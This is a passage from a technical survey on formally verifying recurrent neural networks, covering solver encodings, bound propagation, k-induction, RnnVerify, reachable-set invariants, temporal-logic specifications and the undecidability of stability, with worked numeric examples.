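| r₃ = 1, r₂ = 1, r₁ = 0 | 1.5 |
| r₃ = 1, r₂ = 1, r₁ = 1 | 1.75 |

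The first relaxation gives 1.926, which is too loose. After three splits, every branch has a maximum of 1.75 or less, and the solver returns exactly 1.75. Tighter upper bounds u would have made the splits unnecessary. The ReLU's input never exceeds 1 at the first step, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, and with these values for u the first relaxation gives 1.75.

A network with n units run for T steps can have up to 2^(nT) on/off patterns. Branch and bound is practical only when the relaxations rule out most of them early.

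An SMT solver needs no constants because it treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases: z ≥ 0 and w = z, or z ≤ 0 and w = 0. When a combination of choices leads to conflicting inequalities, the solver records the conflict and rules out that combination. Akintunde and colleagues used a MILP solver but remark that an SMT solver could be used instead.

### Following the set of reachable states

Another approach computes, step by step, the set of hidden states that the network can reach. For ReLU networks whose inputs come from a polytope (a region with flat faces), each of these sets is a finite union of polytopes, and Zhang and colleagues compute it exactly. For each polytope, a MILP solver lists the on/off patterns that can occur inside it. The update is linear on the smaller polytope where each pattern holds, so the method only has to apply the update to that polytope's corners and compute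 the new faces.

In the two-unit network, the states reachable after two steps form a region with four corners, where b lies between 0 and 1 and a lies between 0 and 1 + 0.5b. The slanted edge means that a can be large only when b is large, because b stores the previous value of a.

The number of pieces can multiply at every step. When it exceeds a chosen limit, Zhang and colleagues merge the pieces that came from the same polytope into their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. The hull may include unreachable states, so if it overlaps the unsafe region, the method goes back to the last exact pieces and propagates them more precisely. The geometric computations use rounded arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues believe the rounding errors are insignificant but do not bound them, so their "exact" results are slightly weaker than proofs about the network's equations.

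*Bound propagation* takes much less computation, because in its simplest form it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. For the two-unit network, it gives 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 after two steps. These bounds allow the state a = 1.5, b = 0, which the network can never reach, because if b is 0, the previous a was 0, and the current a is at most 1.

Such lost connections can accumulate. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory unit s that starts at 0:

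y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  s(t+1) = ReLU(s(t) + y₁ − y₂)

Since y₁ is never larger than y₂, s stays at 0. Bound propagation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, with y₁ at most 1 and y₂ at least 0, so its upper bound on s grows by 1 at every step. It can prove s ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. A MILP solver accounts for the inputs that y₁ and y₂ share, so it finds the true value of 0.

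*Linear* bound propagation keeps part of this connection. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use it to prove that small changes to an input sequence cannot change a classifier's answer. Each ReLU whose input range includes both signs gets two parallel lines that enclose it:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ w ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The computation then runs backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden state. To get an upper bound, it replaces every unit with a positive weight by its upper line and every unit with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the last input and the previous hidden state, and the computation repeats the replacement until only inputs remain. A simple formula then gives the largest possible value. The classifier's answer is safe if the lower bound on the correct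 class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all the other scores.

In the example with s, the terms in x₂ now partly cancel, and the upper bound grows by 0.5 per step instead of 1. It is still too high, since the true value never grows. Lin and Hong reduce such errors by splitting. They choose a unit at a particular step whose input range crosses zero, treat its positive and negative ranges as separate cases, and recompute the bounds for all later steps. Both cases have to pass. Splitting y₁ in the example removes the error, because y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ in one case and −x₁ − x₂ in the other, and neither can be positive. Lin and Hong process early steps first because an error there passes through every later update. They rank units by their estimated influence on the correct score, split only the top-ranked ones, and return "unknown" when they reach a depth limit.

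Bound propagation also helps the exact methods. Hosseini and colleagues run it first and call the MILP solver only if the bounds don't settle whether the property holds. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input never changes sign, that ReLU needs no binary variable. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂.

### Smooth activations and gates

Tanh and the sigmoid are curved, so no finite number of on/off choices describes them exactly. A linear solver has to enclose each curve between straight lines. Splitting the range into smaller parts allows tighter lines, but a gap always remains. A proof obtained this way is still sound, because the lines contain every true value. A violation the solver finds may exist only in the gap, so the user has to replay it on the real network. If the violation does not recur there, the result is "unknown" rather than a counterexample.

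Unlike a plain recurrent network, an LSTM multiplies its stored memory at each step by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input and hidden state. A product of two variables is not linear, so verifiers usually enclose it with four planes. Suppose the gate can take any value from 0 to 1 and the memory any value from 0 to 2. If the gate is 0.5 and the memory is 1, the product is 0.5, but the planes allow anything from 0 to 1. A later step multiplies this uncertain memory by another uncertain gate. Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues can accommodate LSTMs in principle, but their experiments use plain recurrent layers.

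The environment in a closed loop raises a similar difficulty. The equations for pendulums and landers contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise-linear approximations. Akintunde and colleagues replace their pendulum's equations with a ReLU network. Unless the constraints also account for the approximation error, the result holds only for the approximate environment.

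### Induction

Unrolling cannot prove that b ≤ 2 at every step, no matter how many copies of the network it uses, so verifiers use induction for such properties. An *inductive invariant*, like an invariant ellipsoid in control theory, is a set of hidden states that contains the starting state and that the network cannot leave under any allowed input. If every state in the set satisfies the property, the property holds at every step. When linear inequalities describe the set, a solver can check that the network cannot leave it by searching for a state in the set and an allowed input that together lead outside it in a single update.

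The simplest candidate is the property itself. For b ≤ 2, this gives ordinary induction, or 1-induction:

- *Base case.* The network starts with b(0) = 0, so the property holds at first.
- *Induction step.* The solver looks for a state with b(t) ≤ 2 that leads to b(t+1) > 2. It finds a(t) = 100, b(t) = 0. Since b(t+1) = a(t), the next value of b is 100, and the proof fails.

The network can never reach a = 100, so this case indicates that the assumption is too weak, not that the property is false.

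*k-induction* supplies more information by assuming several good steps in a row. Gurfinkel and Ivrii, in *K-Induction without Unrolling*, describe it as the first successful technique for proving unbounded properties with solvers for Boolean logic. The base case covers the first k steps from the starting state. The induction step considers any k consecutive states that satisfy the property, reachable or not, and requires the next state to satisfy it too. With k = 2, the proof for b ≤ 2 goes through:

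- *Base case.* b(0) = 0, and b(1) = a(0) = 0.
- *Induction step.* Assume that b(t) ≤ 2 and b(t+1) ≤ 2. Because b(t+1) = a(t), it follows that a(t) ≤ 2. Then 0.5a(t) + x(t) is at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2, so a(t+1) ≤ 2. Finally, b(t+2) = a(t+1), so b(t+2) ≤ 2.

The solver finds no state from which b ≤ 2 holds for two consecutive steps and then fails, which proves b ≤ 2 for all time using only two copies of the update. The invariant interval [0, 2] for a gives the same result, but k-induction doesn't require anyone to supply the bound on a, because b ≤ 2 at the second step implies it.

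*Scaling up the formal verification of Lustre programs with SMT-based techniques* (Hagen and Tinelli, 2008) automates k-induction for Lustre, a programming language for embedded control systems. The procedure tries increasing values of k. If a base case fails, the SMT solver returns a run that violates the property. If the base case and the induction step both succeed, the procedure has proved the property. The procedure is sound, but for some true properties it keeps increasing k forever.

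Even for a small network, k-induction can fail to prove a true property, however large k is. Let p(t+1) = ReLU(p(t)) and q(t+1) = ReLU(q(t) + p(t)), with both units starting at 0. They stay at 0, so q ≤ 2 always holds. But for any k above 1, if the solver starts from the unreachable state q = 0, p = 2/(k − 1), the first k values of q are at most 2 and the next exceeds 2. Gurfinkel and Ivrii note that k-induction proves every true property, for some k, if the solver considers only paths that never repeat a state. Their result is for systems of Boolean variables, which have finitely many states. It does not help here because q increases at every step on the path above, so no state repeats. The remedy is to prove by ordinary induction that p is always 0, and then assume this when proving the bound on q.

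Hagen and Tinelli's logic has linear arithmetic and if-then-else, so it can express a ReLU network with rational weights directly. Even so, Jacoby and colleagues, Hosseini and Lomuscio, Hosseini and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all search for an inductive invariant without using k-induction with k above 1. Akintunde and colleagues, and Lin and Hong, treat only bounded properties.

### RnnVerify and bounds that grow with time

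RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, replaces the long unrolled network with a single update at an unspecified time. In the earlier example, a unit adds up inputs between −3 and 3, and the property to verify is that its value stays below 16 for the first five steps. RnnVerify turns the stored value m, which normally comes from the previous step, into an ordinary input and adds the step number t as another. The result is a feed-forward *snapshot network* with only one more unit than the original, however long the sequence is.

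The snapshot network alone doesn't restrict the value of m, so RnnVerify searches for a bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1), where t − 1 is the number of inputs the unit has already processed. For each candidate α, it sends two queries to Marabou, a solver for feed-forward networks. One query checks that the bound is an invariant, meaning that if m ≤ α(t − 1) before the update, the new value ReLU(m + x) is at most αt. The other uses the bound to check the property.

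| α | Does the limit survive an update? | Does the unit stay below 16? | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No: at t = 1, m = 0 and x = 3 give 3, which is above 2 | not checked | raise α |
| 4 | Yes | Not proved: at t = 5, m = 16 and x = 3 give 19 | lower α |
| 3 | Yes | Yes: the new value is at most 15 | stop with a proof |

For a single unit, a binary search finds a suitable α or shows that none exists to within a small tolerance. When a layer has several memory units, their limits can depend on one another, and tightening one may invalidate another. RnnVerify then uses a MILP solver to choose all the upper and lower limits together, minimizing the total distance between upper and lower limits. This MILP includes constraints for every step up to the horizon but covers only one layer at a time, so it is much simpler than an unrolled network. Marabou must still confirm that the chosen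 limits are an invariant. If they are, but are too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify forces the MILP solver to choose tighter ones.

This is one-step induction with a limit that changes over time. It works well for a unit that can grow steadily but poorly for the two-unit network. The smallest α that works for unit a is 1, which shows only that a is at most the number of inputs so far. At the third step, the stored value is then at most 2 and the new value at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2, so this limit cannot settle whether a(3) ≤ 1.8. The same limit proves b ≤ 2 only for the first three steps, although b never exceeds 2. Jacoby and colleagues observe this problem in their tests on speaker-recognition networks, where the limits keep growing with time while the units' values mostly do not. RnnVerify also requires a horizon for every query, so it proves properties only up to that horizon, even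 though its argument is inductive. The snapshot construction would also work with other kinds of limit, including constant ones.

### Growing and shrinking sets

For properties with no horizon, Hosseini and Lomuscio start from the set C of safe states of the environment. They compute every action the network could take as long as all its observations come from C, and check that each action takes every state in C back into C. This test is sound but demanding, because it combines every safe state with every possible action. For example, a network that controls a cart on a track fails if it ever pushes right, even if it only does so near the left-hand edge, because the test also applies that push to a cart near the right-hand edge.

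Hosseini and colleagues instead keep track of which hidden states go with which states of the environment. They run two searches side by side.

The search for a *minimal* invariant starts from the initial states and computes the set of states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If any set contains a state that violates the property, the property is false. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the network can reach no new states, and the union is an invariant.

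The search for a *maximal* invariant starts from all possible states, including unreachable ones, and repeatedly applies the update to the whole set. If every remaining state satisfies the property after some number of updates, the property holds from that step onwards for any starting state. The other search has already covered the earlier steps.

Hosseini and colleagues tested both on a cart that balances a pole. They proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, but found violations for a network with one such layer. In one case with a 32-unit layer, the search for a minimal invariant succeeded after only three steps.

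Neither search can prove b ≤ 2 in the two-unit network. The minimal search never finishes from the starting state, because the largest possible a rises at every step and each new set therefore contains states that the earlier ones did not. If the possible states are those with a and b between 0 and 100, the maximal search gives upper limits for a of 51, 26.5, 14.25 and so on, which approach 2 from above but never reach it. Both searches succeed on slightly different problems. The maximal search proves b ≤ 2.1 after 11 updates, because the network contracts and the effect of its starting state fades. If the network may start anywhere with a and b between 0 and 2, the minimal search finishes after one update. Both searches fail on the original problem because the network approaches the limit without ever reaching it, but 2-induction can prove such a limit easily.

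Zhang and colleagues build an invariant by enlarging a polytope. They compute where one update takes it. If the result lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. If not, they push its faces outwards until it also contains the result, and try again. If the polytope grows into the unsafe region, they stop, take one exact step and start again from there. In the two-unit network, the faces would keep moving outwards forever, each time by half as much as before. A standard technique called *widening* forces such a process to end by dropping the constraints that keep moving, but without the upper limit on a, the method could not prove b ≤ 2.

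In the dot-motion task, an invariant is valid only while the input constraints stay the same, so Zhang and colleagues look for separate invariants for the 50 steps in which the dots move and the 50 steps in which the network responds. The overall property still has a finite horizon, but with the invariants there is no need to propagate safe polytopes through all the remaining steps.

### Counterexamples and unreachable states

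If a method starts from the true initial state and encodes every update exactly, the network can produce any violation it returns. Methods that summarise the past don't guarantee this. For example, when RnnVerify's second query has a solution, the stored values in that solution may be impossible at that step. The tool can then tighten its limits, but if that doesn't help, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

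Some counterexamples would also need to be infinitely long. For example, a run refutes the claim that a pendulum eventually swings upright only if the pendulum never reaches the upright position. Hosseini and colleagues look for a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, since the network and its environment could then repeat the loop forever. Their published algorithm tests whether the sets of states at two different steps overlap, which is not enough to prove that a lasso exists. Consider a countdown that starts at either 3 or 2. The value 2 occurs at step 0 in one run and at step 1 in the other, so the sets overlap, yet every countdown reaches 0. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice, which a MILP can express by setting the variables for the two steps equal.

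In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that boxes around the hidden state include combinations of values that no real history produces, and that a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a network that almost always fails from one that very rarely does. They train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur, then draw samples to estimate what share of those states leads to a bad action, with a stated error and confidence level.

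This estimate of a volume of hidden states is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't measure how often they fail, because a network may spend most of its time in a small part of the space. Sampling can also miss a rare failure altogether, and one input sequence that tips the balancing robot over may be reason enough for its operator not to deploy it.

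## Which properties each method can state

A method can prove a requirement only if the requirement is written in a form the method accepts. Control-theoretic certificates work with inequalities between sizes, such as the size of the output and the size of the input, while solver-based verifiers work with formulas about particular values at particular steps. The table lists eight common kinds of requirement, how each method handles them, and what evidence would show that a requirement is false.

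| Requirement | Control-theoretic certificate | Solver-based verifier | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without input, the state returns to rest | Proves it directly | Checks any fixed number of steps, which is not a proof on its own | A state other than rest to which the network keeps returning |
| The gain is at most γ | Proves it directly | Checks a fixed number of steps, if the solver accepts quadratic constraints | One finite input sequence |
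| Two runs under the same input converge | Proves it directly, as contraction | Checks a fixed number of steps with two copies of the network | Two runs that stay apart for ever |
| The state stays within a given bound for ever | Proves it with an invariant set | Proves it by induction | One finite run |
| The output is below a threshold at step t | Proves it only through a bound on size, which may be too loose | Expresses it directly, and exactly for ReLU | One run of t steps |
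| Small changes to one input sequence leave its label unchanged | Proves it from an incremental gain and one simulated run | Expresses it directly | One changed sequence with another label |
| If this input arrives, that output follows within five steps | Cannot express it in general | Expresses it directly | One run in which the output fails to follow |
| The state eventually reaches a target | Proves it if the target surrounds the point to which all runs converge | Proves it by finding a deadline that every run meets | A run that repeats for ever and misses the target |

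The last column contains only runs, because a search for a certificate never produces a counterexample. For example, fourteen inputs equal to 1, followed by zeros, refute the claim that unit a of the two-unit network has a gain of at most 1.9. The input energy is 14 and the output energy is about 50.7, so the ratio of their square roots is 1.902. A MILP cannot express these sums of squares exactly, but a simple numerical search would find the sequence.

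### From total energy to a single step

Suppose unit a has a proven ℓ2 gain of 2 and its input satisfies |x(t)| ≤ 1. Over the first 100 steps, the input energy is at most 100, so the output energy is at most 2² · 100 = 400. The gain bound allows all of this energy to arrive in one step, in which case a would be 20. The gain therefore proves only |a| ≤ 20 over these steps, although a never reaches 2. Over T steps the bound is 2√T, which grows with T and gives no limit for an endless sequence.

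The certificate that proves the gain gives slightly more information than the gain alone. It uses P = 2, so the stored energy 2a² must also fit within the budget of 400, which gives |a| ≤ 14.1. This bound still grows with √T, whereas the invariant interval [−2, 2] holds at every step.

Upper bounds on size also cannot prove that an output will be large enough, and better constraints cannot remove this limit. For example, a specification might require unit b to reach at least 0.9 within five steps whenever x ≥ 0.9. The two-unit network meets this requirement because a is never negative, so an input of at least 0.9 makes a at least 0.9 one step later, and b copies that value at the next step. A network whose units are always zero fails the requirement, yet it has zero gain, contracts, and stays within any bound, so no upper bound on the gain, however small, can rule it out.

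Contraction can prove some "eventually" properties. If the input to the two-unit network stops when a is at most 2, then a is at most 2 · 0.5^t after t further steps. The certificate therefore proves that a eventually falls below 0.1, and that it does so within five steps. However, the target must include a region around the resting point. If a starts above zero, it never becomes exactly zero, so "a eventually equals 0" is false even though a converges to 0.

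### A certified radius around one input sequence

Marzari and Marchesini observe that most verification methods for recurrent networks target local robustness over a fixed horizon, which requires that small changes to a given input sequence not change the network's answer. An incremental gain, combined with one simulated run, can also prove this property.

Suppose a classifier reads T inputs and then gives each class a score. On the original sequence, the correct class c leads every other class by at least m. Now change the inputs by Δx(t), with total size

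‖Δx‖ = √(Σ|Δx(t)|²)

and leave the starting state as it was. If the incremental gain from the inputs to the scores is at most γ, the vector of final scores moves by at most γ‖Δx‖. The lead of c over another class j is the difference of two entries of that vector, so it changes by at most √2 times as much. The answer therefore stays the same whenever

‖Δx‖ < m / (√2 γ)

If the limit applies to each step separately, with |Δx(t)| ≤ δ, then ‖Δx‖ is at most δ√T and the condition becomes δ < m / (γ√(2T)).

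Suppose unit a labels a sequence "high" if a(3) > 1. The inputs 1, 1 and 0.5 give a(3) = 1.25, a margin of 0.25. The factor √2 does not apply here because a single score is compared with a fixed threshold.

| Bound used | Certified radius, total size | Certified radius, each step |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental gain of 2 | 0.125 | 0.072 |
| The same certificate, with its stored energy | 0.177 | 0.102 |
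| Difference in a never exceeds 2δ | – | 0.125 |
| Exact answer | 0.218 | 0.143 |

The exact answers come from the three-step formula. As long as the ReLU stays active, a(3) changes by 0.25Δx(0) + 0.5Δx(1) + Δx(2), and lowering every input by 0.143 brings a(3) down to the threshold. A solver would find the same values by unrolling the network. The plain gain certifies about half of the exact radius.

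In exchange, the certificate covers every sequence. A tool such as Lin and Hong's has to analyse each new input sequence separately, whereas a user with an incremental gain only has to run the network and divide the margin by the gain to get a certified radius. This is useful when the sequences are not known in advance, because a local check cannot be run without the input. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) gives the same reason for going beyond local checks in feed-forward networks. The radius still depends on the margin, so it is close to zero for a sequence near the decision boundary.

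### Two copies of the network

Solvers can also check properties of pairs of runs, known as 2-safety properties. They usually do this by *self-composition*, which places two copies of the network in one problem and adds constraints that link their inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains how this turns a 2-safety property into an ordinary property of the doubled network. A counterexample is then a pair of runs. For a recurrent network, the solver unrolls both copies.

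When two copies of unit a run for three steps under the constraints |x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ δ, the solver computes 1.75δ as the largest possible difference between a(3) and a′(3). The control-theoretic bound of 2δ holds for every horizon, but the solver's result is exact for three steps.

The copies need links inside the network as well as at the inputs. Suppose δ = 0.01 and a tool bounds each copy on its own. After one step both a and a′ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the tool can prove only that they differ by at most 1, when the true limit is 0.01. The twin-network encoding puts both copies in one MILP and adds constraints between them. *DiffRNN* (2020), which compares a recurrent network with a modified version of it, bounds the difference directly. It rewrites the difference between two activations, σ(x′) − σ(x), as σ(x + d) − σ(x), where d = x′ − x, and computes linear bounds on this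 function of x and d. For ReLU, the slope restriction from the incremental certificates provides a simple link, because the difference between two outputs always lies between zero and the difference between their inputs.

Induction extends such results to all time. For example, a solver can check that if two states satisfy |a − a′| ≤ 2δ, they still do after a single update of each copy, which means they always will. Someone has to propose this set of state pairs first, and it can come from a control-theoretic certificate. Solvers can check a stability certificate in much the same way.

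Unrolling without induction cannot prove that a network returns to rest. Let sat(z) be the function that cuts z off at −1 and 1, and consider the single unit

h(t+1) = sat(1.01 h(t))

If h starts within 0.001 of zero, it stays within 0.01 for 231 steps and can exceed that limit at step 232. A 200-step check therefore finds no violation, even though the unit never returns to zero from any nonzero start. Replacing 1.01 with a number closer to 1 can delay the violation by any number of steps, so no fixed horizon is long enough for all such units. A solver can refute stability with a single query for a nonzero state that one update leaves unchanged, which returns h = 1.

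### Temporal logic over real numbers

To state requirements such as "within five steps" and "eventually" precisely, Hosseini and colleagues use linear temporal logic, a standard notation in software verification. In their version, the basic statements are linear inequalities such as "the cart's position is at most 1", and the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine them. The requirement on b becomes "always, if x ≥ 0.9, then b ≥ 0.9 within five steps". A solver can prove it by checking two updates from every state that satisfies the invariant a ≥ 0.

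Operators can also be nested. In one experiment, for example, agents move around a plane with several landmarks. One formula requires an agent to reach a landmark and remain at one, and another requires it to keep returning to landmarks. The experiment checks versions of both formulas with a time limit on each operator.

Different operators need different kinds of proof. Hosseini and colleagues set out which techniques can work for each, though none of them is certain to succeed:

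| Formula | What can prove it | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always p | An invariant in which p holds | A finite run |
| Eventually p | A check that every run reaches p by some deadline | A lasso, or an invariant in which p is false |
| q until p | A check that every run does so by some deadline | A finite run, a lasso, or an invariant in which p is false |

A finite run can disprove "always p" but cannot prove it, and it can prove "eventually p" but cannot disprove it. A user who wants both proofs and disproofs therefore has to use at least two techniques.

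No single formula of this logic can express convergence to rest or ℓ2 gain, the two properties that certificates handle most naturally. The nearest formula to convergence is "eventually, |h| stays below ε forever", but convergence requires this for every positive ε, and a formula contains only finitely many thresholds. It therefore cannot distinguish a run that goes to zero from one that settles at a positive value smaller than all of them. The logic cannot express ℓ2 gain because that property compares sums over whole sequences.

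Some properties concern how the input changes from one step to the next. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a temporal logic for finite sequences in which a single inequality can relate the current vector to the next one. A user writes one formula for the inputs and another for the outputs, and chooses a sequence length k. For example, the input formula can say that every value is at least as large as the one before it. They prove that the sequences of length k that satisfy a formula form a finite union of polyhedra. A ReLU network maps such a union to another such union, so verification means checking whether the resulting set lies inside the set described by the output formula.

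The tests of this idea used very small networks with random weights and sequences of three numbers. One property held completely: if the first input is no larger than the second, the network outputs the second class. It was false that rising inputs always lead to the second class. For false properties, the tool also estimates the share of possible outputs that satisfy the formula, which was 17.4% in this case. This share is measured by volume, and it can differ greatly from the share of input sequences that behave correctly because a network can map many inputs to a small region of outputs. The experiments show that the logic can express such properties, but they provide no evidence about trained networks of practical size.

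Users may also want to know which situations lead to failure. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes reachable sets forward and backward and uses them to derive a sufficient condition for safety and to identify unsafe sequences.

### Automata as specifications

When the inputs are symbols instead of numbers, a finite automaton can serve as the specification. It has a finite set of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts a string if it ends in a designated state. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) consider recurrent networks that accept or reject strings, and ask whether the automaton accepts every string that the network accepts. For a network that recognises XML documents, the automaton might require every opening tag to have a matching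 closing tag somewhere after it. Such a specification applies to strings of any length.

Their procedure builds a simplified model of the network and compares it with the specification:

1. A learning algorithm, Dana Angluin's L*, asks the network about chosen strings and constructs a small automaton that agrees with its answers.
2. A standard algorithm compares this automaton with the specification. If the learned automaton accepts a forbidden string, the procedure runs that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, the string is a counterexample; otherwise it goes back to L*, which corrects the model.
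3. If the learned automaton accepts no forbidden string, the procedure draws random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the model rejects. Such a string also goes back to L*. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the property holds.

A counterexample from this procedure is a real violation, because the network has been run on that string. A positive answer is only statistical, so the procedure is not sound in the sense used for other verifiers. In the experiments, a positive answer meant, with at least 99.95% confidence, that a random string had less than a 0.05% chance of violating the specification. The random strings consist of independently chosen symbols with a fixed chance of stopping after each one, so very long strings are rare.

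Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTM networks to imitate random automata and checked them against 138 specifications, with a ten-minute limit for each check. They compared their procedure with random testing alone and with a method that learns a complete automaton before checking it.

| Method | Specifications with a mistake found | Average time (s) | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
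| Random testing | 122 | 92 | 111 |
| Learn first, then check | 30 | 444 | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 | 11 |

Random testing found mistakes for 13 more specifications than the property-directed procedure did. The procedure therefore missed violations of at least 13 specifications, either by reporting that the property held or by running out of time. The procedure's advantages are speed and short counterexamples.

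The learned automaton can also extend one counterexample to a family of them. In one case the network wrongly accepted the string abcee, and the automaton contained a loop that reads abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such patterns for 81 of the 109 mistakes. A solver with a horizon of ten symbols would cover only the first two strings in the abcee family.

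### What no algorithm can decide

To prove that bounded properties of piecewise-linear systems are decidable, Hosseini and colleagues expand each formula into statements about single steps. The formula "p within two steps" means "p now, or p after one step, or p after two", and any other bounded formula expands similarly. Each part is a linear inequality at one step, which a MILP can express. Their written proof combines separate answers for the parts, which isn't enough for a formula like "p or q", because every run may satisfy it even though some runs violate p and others violate q. The theorem still holds, because a MILP can encode the negation of the whole formula, and a solver can then search for a single run that satisfies the negation.

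For smooth activations such as tanh, *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about stability in a broad class of nonlinear systems. An algorithm can generally decide bounded versions of the question if the answer may be off by a small numerical tolerance, but the unbounded versions are generally undecidable.

Hosseini and colleagues' undecidability proof for unbounded formulas relies on the fact that recurrent networks can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The environment returns each action to the network as its next observation, so the loop can carry out any computation. Deciding whether an action ever exceeds a threshold is then as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops.

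That proof concerns what happens from given starting states. Stability concerns every starting state at once, and it could in principle have been easier. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, show that it is not. They study networks of the form

h(t+1) = sat(A h(t))

where sat acts on each unit separately and A is a matrix of rational numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every such A, whether all starting states converge to zero. They encode a Turing machine's tape in the digits of the state, so that moving the tape means multiplying or dividing by a constant. They then use an earlier theorem, due to Hooper, that no algorithm can tell whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration.

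Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, carries the result over to ReLU with a short identity:

sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

Korda applies it to linear systems controlled by a ReLU network, but it also covers the plain update rule. For each saturated unit with input z, the recurrent network uses two ReLU units, one with input z + 1 and one with input z − 1. The first unit's output minus the second's, minus 1, equals the saturated unit's output exactly, so deciding the stability of the ReLU network would decide the stability of the original system.

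Contraction is also undecidable. Blondel and colleagues show that stability remains undecidable even if some power of A is zero, which means the network would reach zero in finitely many steps if it never saturated. Within this class, a stable network reaches exactly zero after some fixed number of steps from any starting state. Any two runs are equal from then on, and their difference can grow only by a limited factor before then, so the network is contracting. A contracting network is also stable, because zero is one of its runs and all others converge to it. An algorithm that decided contraction would therefore decide stability for this class.

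The difficulty arises even in small systems. Blondel and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous piecewise-linear maps with three state variables. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends it to model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The result holds even with three states, six inputs and a plan of a single step. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) also recalls a proof by Blondel and Tsitsiklis for a related class, linear systems that switch between several matrices, that no algorithm can decide whether all trajectories stay bounded.

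### When the search for a certificate fails

Although stability is undecidable, Blondel and colleagues describe a procedure, which they credit to Eduardo Sontag, that eventually confirms the stability of any stable saturated system. It first checks that all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, so that the network converges as long as no unit saturates. It then starts from the box where every unit lies between −1 and 1 and computes the set of states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If one of these sets lies strictly inside the box, no unit saturates from then on, and the eigenvalues guarantee convergence.

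For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5. From a start in the box, the largest possible value of the first unit is 1 after one step, 1 after two and 0.75 after three. The second unit is at most 0.5 after one step, and this bound halves with each later step. After three steps the set lies strictly inside the box. This completes the proof, because unrolling covers the first three steps and the eigenvalue test covers all later steps.

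If the network is unstable, the procedure may run forever, and there is no general rule for when to stop it. Blondel and colleagues show that, for any computable function of the number of units, some saturated networks whose runs all eventually reach zero take more steps to get there than the function's value. A parallel search for runs that repeat would disprove stability in many cases, such as the unit with factor 1.01, but not in all, because some unstable saturated systems have no repeating run other than staying at zero.

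The search for a matrix P, by contrast, is a single convex problem of fixed size, and an algorithm can in principle always settle whether it has a solution. If every stable network passed such a test, the test would decide stability, which no algorithm can do, so some stable networks must fail it. The same argument applies to any sound test that always finishes, however good its quadratic constraints are. An SDP solver's report that no solution exists therefore shows only that there is no certificate of that form, up to numerical error.

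Korda replaces the quadratic function V with polynomials of higher degree, which leads to larger SDPs that can prove more. Because stability is undecidable, no computable formula can give the degree at which to stop, and for some stable systems every one of these SDPs may fail. But if the state shrinks geometrically and a further technical assumption holds, a suitable polynomial exists on any closed and bounded region.

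If the search for a certificate fails, it makes sense to look for a counterexample before enlarging the certificate. A solver can search for a state other than rest to which the network returns after one step, then after two, and so on. For the unit h(t+1) = tanh(1.5h(t)), this search finds the equilibrium near 0.858 on the first attempt. If neither search succeeds, the question stays open. According to Löfberg, a general method must allow inconclusive answers, rely on sufficient conditions, or run forever on some problems.

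The difficult cases behind these theorems are networks whose weights encode computations, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce them. Some restricted classes are also decidable, including saturated networks with a symmetric matrix A, and networks that are stable by construction need no search. Experiments are needed to measure how often ordinary networks fail a test they should pass.

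## How many true properties each method fails to prove

Counting the true properties that a method fails to prove requires knowing which properties are true, and for a trained network this is usually unknown. Researchers therefore measure this conservatism indirectly. When a method proves a bound, such as an upper limit on gain, they compare it with the worst behaviour that a search can find, and the true value lies between the two. When a method answers yes-or-no questions, they count how many properties it proves. The unproved properties are a mixture of true ones that the method missed and false ones.

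Small networks whose properties are already known show why a method fails to prove some true properties. A control-theoretic certificate can miss them because of the constraints on the activations, the restriction to quadratic functions V, or the requirement that the certificate hold for every input.

### Two identical units

Take unit a from the two-unit network and add an exact copy of it, c, that receives the same input. The output is the difference between them:

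a(t+1) = ReLU(0.5 a(t) + x(t))

c(t+1) = ReLU(0.5 c(t) + x(t))

y(t) = a(t) − c(t)

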